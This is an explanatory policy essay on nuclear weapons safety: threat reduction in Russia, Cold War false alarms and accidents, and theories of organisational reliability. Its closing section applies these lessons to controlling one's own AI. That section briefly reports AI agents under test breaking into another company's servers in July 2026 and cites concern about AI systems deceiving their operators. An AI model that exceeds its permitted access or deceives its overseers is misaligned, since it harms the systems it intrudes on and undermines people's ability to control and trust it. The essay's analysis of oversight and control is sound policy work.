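Help for Russia went far beyond exchanging technical information. After the failed coup of August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed using up to $400 million of the Pentagon's budget to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Congress passed their amendment in November, and President Bush signed it in December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed, according to NTI (2012). The programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, supplied money, equipment and inspectors. The presidents' unilateral promises in autumn 1991 had left each country to do this kind of work alone.

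The Soviet Union had kept more than 11,000 long-range warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine inherited the third-largest arsenal in the world. American negotiators promised money and technical help for dismantling weapons. This helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give theirs up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). By the end of 1996, the last of their warheads had gone to Russia.

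Moving warheads exposed them to accidents and theft, so the United States supplied armoured blankets, storage containers, safer railway wagons and emergency vehicles. Congress provided about $410 million for this work. The money later helped Russia move warheads from scattered depots to better-protected ones or to dismantling plants.

At the depots, American agencies usually started with measures that were quick to install, such as fences, stronger doors and better locks, and then added alarms, access controls and computerised inventories. The Department of Energy worked at 39 of the Russian Navy's warhead sites and 11 of its nuclear fuel sites, which together held about 4,000 warheads and 60 tonnes of material usable in weapons. The United States did not help at operational sites. This reduced the risk of making Russia's ready forces more effective, but it left the warheads there outside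 the programme.

American contractors and their partners also cut up missiles, bombers and submarines and destroyed silos. The United States budgeted about $2.4 billion for this work between 1993 and 2015, nearly three-quarters of it for Russia and most of the rest for Ukraine. Even adjusted for inflation, that total is well below the lowest cost estimate for the new W87-1 warhead.

The programme also paid for civilian research, so that weapons scientists would have less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that managed much of the work, says it provided civilian employment for more than 22,000 of them. Hecker calls the civilian projects that the Russian state pushed on its laboratories in those years "survival theater" that could not hold on to talented people. But a steady salary could still help keep a bomb designer from working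 for another government, even if the research itself was not useful.

### What do the totals count?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces the programme's final scorecard, from May 2013. The starting figures date from about 1994.

| Item | Starting number | Eliminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
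| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% |

The warhead figure is quoted most often, but it is the least direct. The agency says that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to 7,616 associated warheads". A deactivated warhead has lost the missile that would carry it, but it may still be in a depot.

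The totals also don't show how much would have happened without American money. Russia had accepted treaty limits that required many of these cuts, though in the early 1990s it might have made them late or left the retired missiles to decay. The programme's contribution is clearest in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, where American help was part of the bargain.

Nobody can count the thefts that better fences prevented. In a 2012 review, the National Academy of Sciences found it similarly difficult to measure the results of the programme's newer work on training and professional relationships, and advised the agencies to define measurable objectives before trying to judge success.

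### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Congress usually supported the programme, and annual spending by all agencies on this and related work rose to about $1.65 billion by 2013. But some members objected to paying to disarm a country that was still building weapons. They argued that every dollar the United States spent on dismantling left Russia another dollar to spend on new missiles.

The strength of the objection that aid freed Russian money for new weapons depends on what Russia would have spent without the aid. Suppose a dismantling project costs $100 million. If Russia would otherwise have spent only $20 million on it, the aid frees at most $20 million for new weapons and pays for $80 million of extra dismantling. If Russia would have paid for everything, the aid frees the full $100 million and pays for no extra dismantling. In 1992 Russia had neither the money nor the political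 will to secure its arsenal alone. By 2012 it could afford much of the work, so the objection was considerably stronger at the end of the programme than at the beginning.

The programme also wasted money. In one case, the United States spent about $95 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of missile fuel, but in 2002 Russia disclosed that it had already used the fuel for space launches. Auditors blamed agreements that had not required Russia to deliver the fuel.

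Disputes over access lasted longer. American rules required inspectors to check that equipment was in the right place and working, but the warhead depots were among Russia's most secret sites. The Congressional Research Service, citing a 2003 GAO audit, reports that Russia was slow to say how many depots needed work and refused to let Americans in to design the improvements. A February 2003 agreement allowed some access. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the work, and the two American departments finished most of the warhead-site improvements by the end of 2008.

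Russia complained that Americans could inspect Russian sites but Russians had no such right to visit American ones. China had a similar grievance. After Los Alamos staff visited its test site in 1990, Chinese scientists asked to see the American one in Nevada, and the Department of Energy refused.

### Was Ukraine wrong to disarm?

In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum and promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Since then, many Ukrainians and some Western commentators have argued that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton, who as president pressed Ukraine to disarm, has expressed regret about it.

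In 1991 Ukraine had nuclear warheads on its territory but could not fire them, because Moscow controlled the codes. Usable weapons might well have deterred Russia's later invasion, but to get them Ukraine would have had to replace the locks or rebuild the warheads, then maintain them without Russian factories, during an economic crisis and with both Washington and Moscow opposed. It had capable engineers and might have succeeded after some years. During those years it would also have been running a new, untested command system, with the risk of accidents and unauthorised use, while neighbouring Russia had strong reasons to stop it.

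Russia's invasion shows that the promises Ukraine received were too weak, but it is not evidence that moving the warheads failed to reduce the danger of an accident or theft, which was the programme's purpose. The invasion will make a similar bargain harder to offer, because a government considering giving up its weapons in return for money and written assurances now knows what happened to Ukraine.

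### How cooperation with Russia ended

The legal agreement behind the programme was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension that kept most of the 1992 terms, but that October Russian officials indicated they would let the agreement lapse. Russia could now pay for the work itself and no longer wanted American contractors in sensitive military sites. A narrower agreement, signed on 14 June 2013, let the US Department of Energy keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The Russian defence ministry did not take part, so joint work on warhead security and missile destruction ended.

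Rosatom followed in December 2014, when Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept no more help with security at Russian nuclear sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015) reported that limited work continued in 2015. The U.S. House of Representatives had already tried to forbid further spending in Russia until Russian forces left Ukraine.

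Russia's defence ministry had stopped cooperating before Russia seized Crimea, so money, secrecy and a dislike of being treated as an aid recipient explain the first stage of the break better than the conflict over Ukraine does. That conflict then probably ended what cooperation remained. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* proposed replacing the relationship of donor and recipient with a dialogue between equals. By late 2016 Russia's demands had grown. Hecker (2016) reported that President Putin wanted the United States to reduce NATO's forces in its newer member states, repeal sanctions and pay compensation for them.

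The Arms Control Association doubted that Russia would maintain all the equipment the United States had paid for. Americans can no longer visit the depots to check. They also lost the right to inspect Russia's deployed forces when New START ended.

### Contact with China in 2026

Cooperation with China lasted longest at civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese experts improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes that all of China's nuclear sites eventually benefited, but he admits that Americans don't know how much the military side adopted, because they lost direct contact with it after 1999.

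Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese weapons experts on subjects that did not involve secret hardware, partly to avoid transferring technology. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how the participants modelled terrorist threats and rehearsed responses to a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The pandemic interrupted the programme in 2020.

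Hecker now calls the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent". He sees little political support for it in the United States, and compares a recent congressional report on Chinese access to American research with the Cox committee's report. Thorpe, writing for NTI, also says official channels are down.

Unofficial meetings continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met at the training centre near Beijing, according to NTI (2026), one of the organisers. They discussed using AI to detect intruders, the security of new reactor types, and state attacks on civilian nuclear plants. The published agenda did not include warhead safety.

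## Does the record show good management or luck?

American money for Russian fences and depots was well spent only if good equipment and good management make nuclear weapons safer. The United States has had no accidental nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has led to war. That record may be due to good equipment and management, but a fairly dangerous system could also have produced it with some luck. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s over the same question about power plants, aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested their two main theories on nuclear weapons.

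### Two theories of dangerous organisations

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that designers add safeguards such as alarms and backups because no part of a system is perfect. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is rare. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are most at risk.

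In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. In June 1980, for example, one faulty chip made routine test messages on NORAD's communication lines look like warnings of a missile attack.

A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads quickly to the next. During the same alarm, an officer called a conference partly to say there was no threat, but the conference still led to the take-off of the Pacific commander's emergency aircraft. A missile that can leave its silo two minutes after an order is tightly coupled to that order, but not if its warhead is kept in a depot.

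Perrow's chart of industries places nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning among the complex and tightly coupled systems. He argued that these systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Events move so fast that someone at the top must be in control, but only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected failure. He therefore thought that societies should abandon some systems, or else shrink them or make them simpler and slower.

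High reliability theory began in the mid-1980s, when researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, which seemed likely to have disasters but rarely did. Roberts, a founder of the group, reports in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that these organisations trained constantly and that in an emergency they let the people with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. They also relied on redundancy, meaning backups and double checks. On a carrier, one sailor watched another do a critical job, much as the two-person rule requires with nuclear weapons. Perrow expected extra safeguards to add complexity, but the Berkeley group saw them as one of the reasons for these organisations' good record.

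### Sagan's cases from October 1962

Sagan worked from declassified archives. According to lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, he began with the view that a serious American nuclear accident was a remote possibility. His subject also favoured the optimists, because everyone wanted to prevent a nuclear accident and the military had ample money and discipline. He examined the Cuban missile crisis, the warning system and the crash at Thule. He then used later events, such as a 1973 alert, to check whether the commands had learned from their mistakes, according to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*.

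Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This automatically triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, because they knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis. *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list by Phillips based largely on Sagan's book, reports that a car raced out and stopped the aircraft as they started down the runway. The alarms were linked to protect against sabotage and drills were banned to prevent confusion, but these precautions spread a false alarm to another state and made it more convincing.

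On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Wright, 2015) explains why two checks that should have caught the mistake did not. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked Moorestown's reading were not running. NORAD recognised the error when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

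That afternoon a radar at Laredo, Texas, which had just begun operating, mistook another satellite for two missiles. NORAD believed the report came from Moorestown and so trusted it more.

During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fitted nuclear warheads to nine missiles beside an Atlas that was awaiting a routine test. They launched the Atlas over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962, as scheduled before the crisis. Sagan writes, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), that leaders in Washington did not know about the launch.

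During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports Sagan's claim that they rigged the missiles to launch them independently, and that someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. Phillips describes a less deliberate breach, in which the officers kept the launch equipment and codes in the silo because no guards were available to move them from their separate store. A single operator could then have fired the missile. In both accounts, the officers removed a barrier against unauthorised use at the most dangerous time of the Cold War.

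### When the safeguard causes the trouble

A failure in 1961 shows most clearly how redundancy can mislead people. On 24 November, the Strategic Air Command lost all contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radars. Its officers believed that their several lines, including commercial telephone circuits, were independent, so they had to suspect an attack. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. But all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. If the officers had had only one line, they would probably have suspected a broken cable first.

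A different backup, an armed B-52 near Thule, resolved the alarm by radioing the radar base and confirming that nobody had attacked it. But keeping an armed bomber there risked a crash, and one crashed in 1968. By then Thule also had a "bomb alarm", a sensor that signalled a nuclear flash. If the bomber's weapons had exploded, Phillips writes, the silence of the base and the bomber would have suggested an attack, and this sensor would have seemed to confirm it.

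Adding people can also weaken a check. Suppose an inspector working alone misses one error in 100. If two inspectors check the same work and each relaxes because the other is there, each might miss one in five. Together they would miss one in 25, four times as many as the single inspector.

Sagan accepted Perrow's account of complexity and added that people in an organisation have their own interests, which can compete with safety and keep them from learning. For example, *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that the United States kept its ageing Titan missiles, one of which exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, in service partly as bargaining chips for arms talks.

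Some faults recurred. In 1973, during another alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a Michigan base accidentally set off the alarm, and B-52 crews started their engines. In 1979 simulated attack data got into a live warning display, seventeen years after the test tape caused a similar error at Moorestown. The military built a separate facility for such tests only after the 1979 error. But commanders learned some lessons sooner. After a test launch from Florida briefly worried the Moorestown operators in October 1962, they ordered that warning radar sites receive advance notice of such launches.

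*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military had been less successful than people knew, but more successful than they should have expected. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" and did not accuse the military of incompetence.

### Objections to both theories

Todd La Porte, another founder of the Berkeley group, titled his 1994 reply to Sagan "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and his colleague Gene Rochlin argued that Sagan had misdescribed their theory. They had studied how a few unusual organisations stayed safe, and had not claimed that any organisation could do so.

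Rochlin's 1993 criteria for a high reliability organisation, which Roberts reproduces, support this defence. One criterion is that people notice and criticise a lapse almost immediately. Air traffic controllers meet it, since they handle aircraft all day in view of pilots and passengers. Missile crews never perform their main task, and secrecy hides many of their mistakes. Sagan's findings therefore do not refute the Berkeley research on carriers or air traffic control, but the same defence makes that research weak evidence that nuclear weapons are safe. Roberts also admits that most studies start by choosing organisations that already seem reliable. Unreliable ones may also train hard and have plenty of backups.

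Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides for vague definitions. They point out that Perrow rated nuclear weapons as highly accident-prone, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. He put most manufacturing in a safer category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow had conceded that he might have placed some systems on his chart partly by how often they failed, which would make the theory circular. Air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's examples, is not tightly coupled, because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake.

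How good the safety record of nuclear weapons looks depends on what counts as an accident. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but the Pentagon's own list has thirty-two cases over thirty years in which weapons were burned, lost or broken, including two that scattered plutonium over inhabited or allied territory.

Leveson and colleagues are more persuasive on remedies. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that engineers do better to remove the hazard. The nuclear record supports them. Storing cores separately made an accidental nuclear explosion impossible, and taking the bombs off the Thule patrol removed the danger of a nuclear accident without ending the patrol. Neither measure added a part that could fail. But removing a hazard can reduce readiness, so the military often preferred to add another safeguard.

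### What can survival since 1945 show?

Weiner (2023) writes that people usually tell the history of nuclear near misses as if deterrence "fails safe", with cool heads prevailing and the safeguards working. Weiner contrasts this with the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's view that luck prevented disaster. The difference matters because a government that credits its own skill has less reason to change its practices. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

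Borrie argues that the absence of nuclear explosions in populated areas since 1945 does not prove that deterrence is safe. He borrows an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a turkey grows more confident every day that the farmer means well, until the farmer kills it the day before Thanksgiving. The example shows that a long safe record can end suddenly, but not that the risk is high, since the same warning applies to any event that has never happened.

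The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence about how large the risk has been. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. Avoiding war was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although over the next century a 1% annual risk would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war and a 0.1% risk about 10%.

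A dangerous industry can also go a long time without a catastrophe because many conditions have to coincide to cause one. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the American government counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. According to Perrow, none happened where the wind, the population and the lack of warning combined as they had at Bhopal.

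Hellman looks at how close each year came to disaster as well as how it ended. He compares the years to repeated tosses of a coin that has always come up tails, meaning no nuclear war. If the coin fell flat immediately every time, it is probably weighted towards tails, but if it ever teetered on its edge, that is evidence of danger. He thinks it teetered during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. President Kennedy later estimated that the odds of war had been between one in three and even.

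*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. It found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that even the worst incidents did not come very close to nuclear use. Leveson and colleagues say that Sagan's cases can be read as evidence of either good management or luck.

We can judge each incident by what stopped it and what would have happened if that had failed. At Moorestown the alarm ended before any response had begun, and several people would still have had to make mistakes before a launch. This supports Tertrais. At Goldsboro only one independent safeguard was left, a switch of a type that sometimes operated by mistake. At Vandenberg the main danger was that Soviet officers would misread the launch, which no American safeguard could prevent. Arms Control Wonk points out that the Soviet Union fortunately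 had no early-warning satellite in orbit.

Good judgement by individuals is harder to classify as management or luck. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, trusted "human safeguards" to contain false alarms, whereas Chatham House emphasises that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. NORAD's officers were doing their job when they compared their screens with the sensors in 1980, so the system deserves credit for that success. Arkhipov, however, happened to be aboard one of four Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes, and the captains of the other three would not have had his help.

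### Minot and the missile crews

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Louisiana, where the Air Force was collecting them for retirement. Six mistakenly carried nuclear warheads. People at several stages had skipped the required checks, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the side with the unarmed missiles. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew south the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

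The Air Force had the overlapping checks that high reliability theory recommends, but they failed together because each team assumed the previous one had done its work. Perrow's theory fits less well. He reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and at Minot many people broke clear rules. The system also wasn't tightly coupled, since the mistake lasted a day and a half without causing harm. Sagan's point about competing priorities fits best. Official reviews found that the Air Force had neglected its nuclear mission after the Cold War, and in June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the service's civilian and military heads.

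In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 34 missile launch officers over cheating in proficiency tests, and the number later rose to about ninety. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said they had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass. Chatham House uses the case to argue that harsh inspections and punishments can make people hide their errors. The scandal shows that commanders could no longer rely on frequent testing to judge how well the crews were trained, though it does not show that the crews were incompetent.

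### What made the institutions act?

The table below compares six reforms. Technical evidence alone seldom led to a reform. Decisions usually followed an event that alarmed or embarrassed people outside the command involved, such as a crash on an ally's territory or a newspaper report. By then, someone had often already worked out a solution.

The 1991 initiatives gave up the most military capacity in the least time, because that capacity had lost much of its value as the Cold War ended. The amount of capacity at stake therefore does not explain the delays. The airborne alert ended after missiles had largely replaced it, and the Minuteman change did not begin as a safety measure.

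This comparison has the same weakness as the Berkeley studies because it includes only reforms that happened. Leaving out failed proposals, such as using insensitive explosive in the Trident warheads, may make the institutions look more responsive than they were.

The reforms show good management, but it took luck to get through the years before them. Fowler warned about the SRAM missile in 1974, and it stayed on alert until 1990. The wind was the main reason that the fire at Grand Forks, which happened between those dates, did not reach a bomber's missiles.

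| Reform | What prompted it | Who pushed | Who resisted | How long it took | What the military gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks in Europe, ordered in 1962 | Inspectors found weak American control over weapons on allied aircraft | Congress's atomic energy committee, the laboratories, Kennedy | Much of the military | About 2 years to the order, then 14 to finish | Use without a code, unless commanders held it |
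| End of armed airborne alert, 1968 | The Thule crash, two years after Palomares | Senior Pentagon officials | The Joint Chiefs defended the bomber force; little is public about the flights | 7 years from Goldsboro, 1 day from Thule | About four armed bombers in the air |
| Outside code needed to enable Minuteman missiles, 1977 | A plan to save money on crews | Strategic Air Command | Nobody, as far as is known | At least 4 years with the device in place but no code to enter | The crews' ability to launch independently |
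| Changes to warning-system tests, after 1979–1980 | Two major false alarms | NORAD, with Congress investigating | Nobody, as far as is known | Soon after the alarms, but some 17 years after Moorestown | Nothing significant |
| SRAM missiles off alert bombers, 1990 | A newspaper report and questions in Congress | Fowler, Peurifoy, Moe, members of Congress | The Pentagon and, at first, some Sandia managers | More than 15 years | Short-range nuclear missiles on alert |
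| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | The failed Soviet coup | Bush and Gorbachev | Some Pentagon civilians, who kept cruise missile warheads in storage | About 5 weeks to Bush's announcement | Bomber alert, 450 alert missiles, most tactical weapons |

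## What would it mean to treat one's own AI as a hazard, and who does so?

A stronger nuclear arsenal may deter an enemy, but it does not prevent accidents caused by a faulty chip or a botched repair. Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, applied this point to AI in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expected the American national security establishment to lose control of some of its own creations through accidents, sabotage and unforeseen effects.

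Danzig thought technological superiority could add to this danger. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and they may spend less on safety. In an invented example, a new AI system cuts the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 2% to 1% but brings a 0.5% chance of a serious accident, so its owner's total risk falls from 2% to about 1.5%. If three rivals then copy the system, each with a 1% chance of an accident that would harm everyone, the owner's total risk rises to about 4.4%.

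Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the real figures. He also expected little benefit, and less over time, from keeping "humans in the loop", where a person supervises or approves what a system does. NTI (2025) reports a similar concern among its advisers, that human control of nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient. Danzig wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that can recover from failure.

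By July 2025 he was mainly urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. In a ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he explained that AI can find flaws in software, so whoever uses it first can repair their own systems before a rival attacks them. But he still worried about accidents. If an AI system launched a cyberattack, he said, the victim might not know whether it was deliberate. He also thought people exaggerate how much humans control nuclear decisions even now, because presidents have to rely on satellites and computer models they probably don't understand.

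These positions are compatible if faster adoption includes the experts and testing needed to keep control, and Danzig did want much more expertise in government. But in 2018 he had warned that once people depend on a technology, regaining control of it is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A military that adopts AI quickly will come to depend on it sooner.

### Whose AI is the danger?

Much official concern about AI focuses on rivals' systems or on misuse by criminals and terrorists. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposed an agenda of threat assessment and defence with allies. Such work may be necessary, but it would not help much if an American system, run by loyal Americans, acted against their intentions and they could not reliably correct or stop it. Such loss of control calls for different remedies, just as a nuclear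 weapon needs one kind of protection from thieves and another from fire.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence showed how easily a state can focus on its rivals' AI rather than its own. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable AI weapons, but found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous ones. It did want careful testing to continue. But most American nuclear weapon engineers of the 1950s also believed their designs were safe, until their successors burned some of the parts and found that they could fail.

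More recently, CNAS (2026) describes AI systems that deceive their operators as a new kind of insider threat to the armed forces. It also notes that in 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft even though humans were "in the loop". After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use. A state that hurries to field an unsafe system can therefore lose the capability it wanted, as the United States lost airborne alert after the accidents at Palomares and Thule.

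### A coded lock for AI

Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022 and was one of Zelikow's co-authors, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The NSCAI, on which Matheny served, recommended similar research into standard ways to stop unauthorised people from using an AI weapon or reprogramming it by changing key settings.

As with the nuclear lock, someone other than the user would have to hold the code, and tampering would have to disable the system. Such a lock is easiest to imagine on a drone or a missile. A general-purpose AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Its lock would have to keep the usable weights inside protected hardware, because a thief who got them out could run the model without the code.

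Even a perfect lock would protect only against unauthorised use. It would not stop a system from doing something its authorised user did not intend. The strong link, which protects nuclear weapons against accidents, is a closer counterpart to a safeguard against that danger. The NSCAI suggested a similar safeguard, "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop AI systems from escalating a conflict in specified situations unless a human intervened. Designers would have to specify those situations in advance.

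### Limits, assessors and incident reports

Saltini and Pan propose a limit on accidental nuclear launch, and a similar limit could be set for AI in general. A regulator would have to define what counts as a failure, set the acceptable rate and decide who must prove that a system meets it. Software is easier to test than warheads because a company can run it many thousands of times without destroying anything. By the statistics used for strong links, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support the claim that a model fails in no more than one task in 10,000.

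But a popular model also does far more tasks than a warhead. If it does 100 million a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 10,000 failures a day. Limiting the model to one serious failure a year would require a rate of about one in 36.5 billion. Confirming that rate would take about 110 billion trials, or three years' worth of ordinary use, and the trials would have to resemble that use closely. Numerical limits are therefore more practical for common, minor failures than for the rare, severe ones that matter most. For those, regulators would need to rely on an argument for why the system is safe, as Sandia's engineers did.

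Independent assessors could challenge that argument. They would need access to the system and to the people who built it, and the right to take disputes to an authority above the developer. In 1990, the Drell panel wanted nuclear "red teams" to have that right. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legal requirements for risk assessments, for testing and auditing, and for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. It would still matter who appoints and pays these evaluators, because those who need the company's permission to return have a reason to soften their criticism.

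Incident reporting would require a definition as broad as the Pentagon's for a nuclear weapon accident, so that an AI system that exceeded its permissions would count even if it did no harm. Companies would have to report such events to a body that could compare them, and employees who reported them would need protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists incident reporting as a policy option. Participants said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems might behave in them.

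### Sharing safety methods with a rival

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote that the United States could, if appropriate, share protective features for AI weapons with Russia and China. In an endnote, it doubted whether AI had any real equivalent of the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Such an equivalent would make escalation less likely without making the system much better at fighting. A coded lock doesn't increase a warhead's yield, but making an AI weapon more controllable may well make it more effective.

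RAND gives examples of this problem outside weapons. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave acceptably, but the same method can be used to teach it Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally is meant to make them safer, but in a few cases it has also led to more efficient designs. Better control could increase the total risk if it encouraged China to use AI in more dangerous roles. American officials similarly feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

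RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. It therefore prefers to start with subjects such as risk management and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025. RAND also wants experts to start meeting before they need each other's help, which fits Ding's finding that trust between engineers takes time.

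The armed forces could begin with a narrower agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Both the NSCAI and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggest one modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Each side would have to tell the other something about how its systems behave, and officers would need a channel for explaining an accident before the other side responded.

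### What governments do

The clearest case of a government treating its own AI as a hazard is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. As the NSCAI described it in 2021, the directive requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it, and the weapon must be retested if the way it operates changes. But the directive covers weapon systems, so a model that drafts plans or sorts intelligence may fall outside it. Annett points out in *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University essay, that the directive also leaves open how far humans can and should stay involved as AI becomes more autonomous.

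The Pentagon's current priority is speed. Its "AI-First" strategy of January 2026 seeks to accelerate AI adoption and treats it as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Their endorsement helps create shared norms but does not show what any country has changed.

Governments also test commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, checks how well they can carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure what a model can do when instructed, which is essential for judging misuse. But the risk of losing control of a model also depends on what it does without instructions.

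China had no official national institute of this kind in January 2025, but RAND reported that several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. Key staff at some of them had expressed concern about risks to the whole planet and supported international cooperation. Their statements do not bind Chinese companies, but American experts can talk to the people who made them.

### What companies do

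The closest parallel to the Palomares crash so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a slower pace. In August, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that hardly anyone had treated the break-in as a scandal and argued for stronger federal oversight. It is too early to say whether the break-in will change more than the Palomares crash did, after which the armed flights continued for two years.

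Anthropic also slowed down temporarily that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models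 to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

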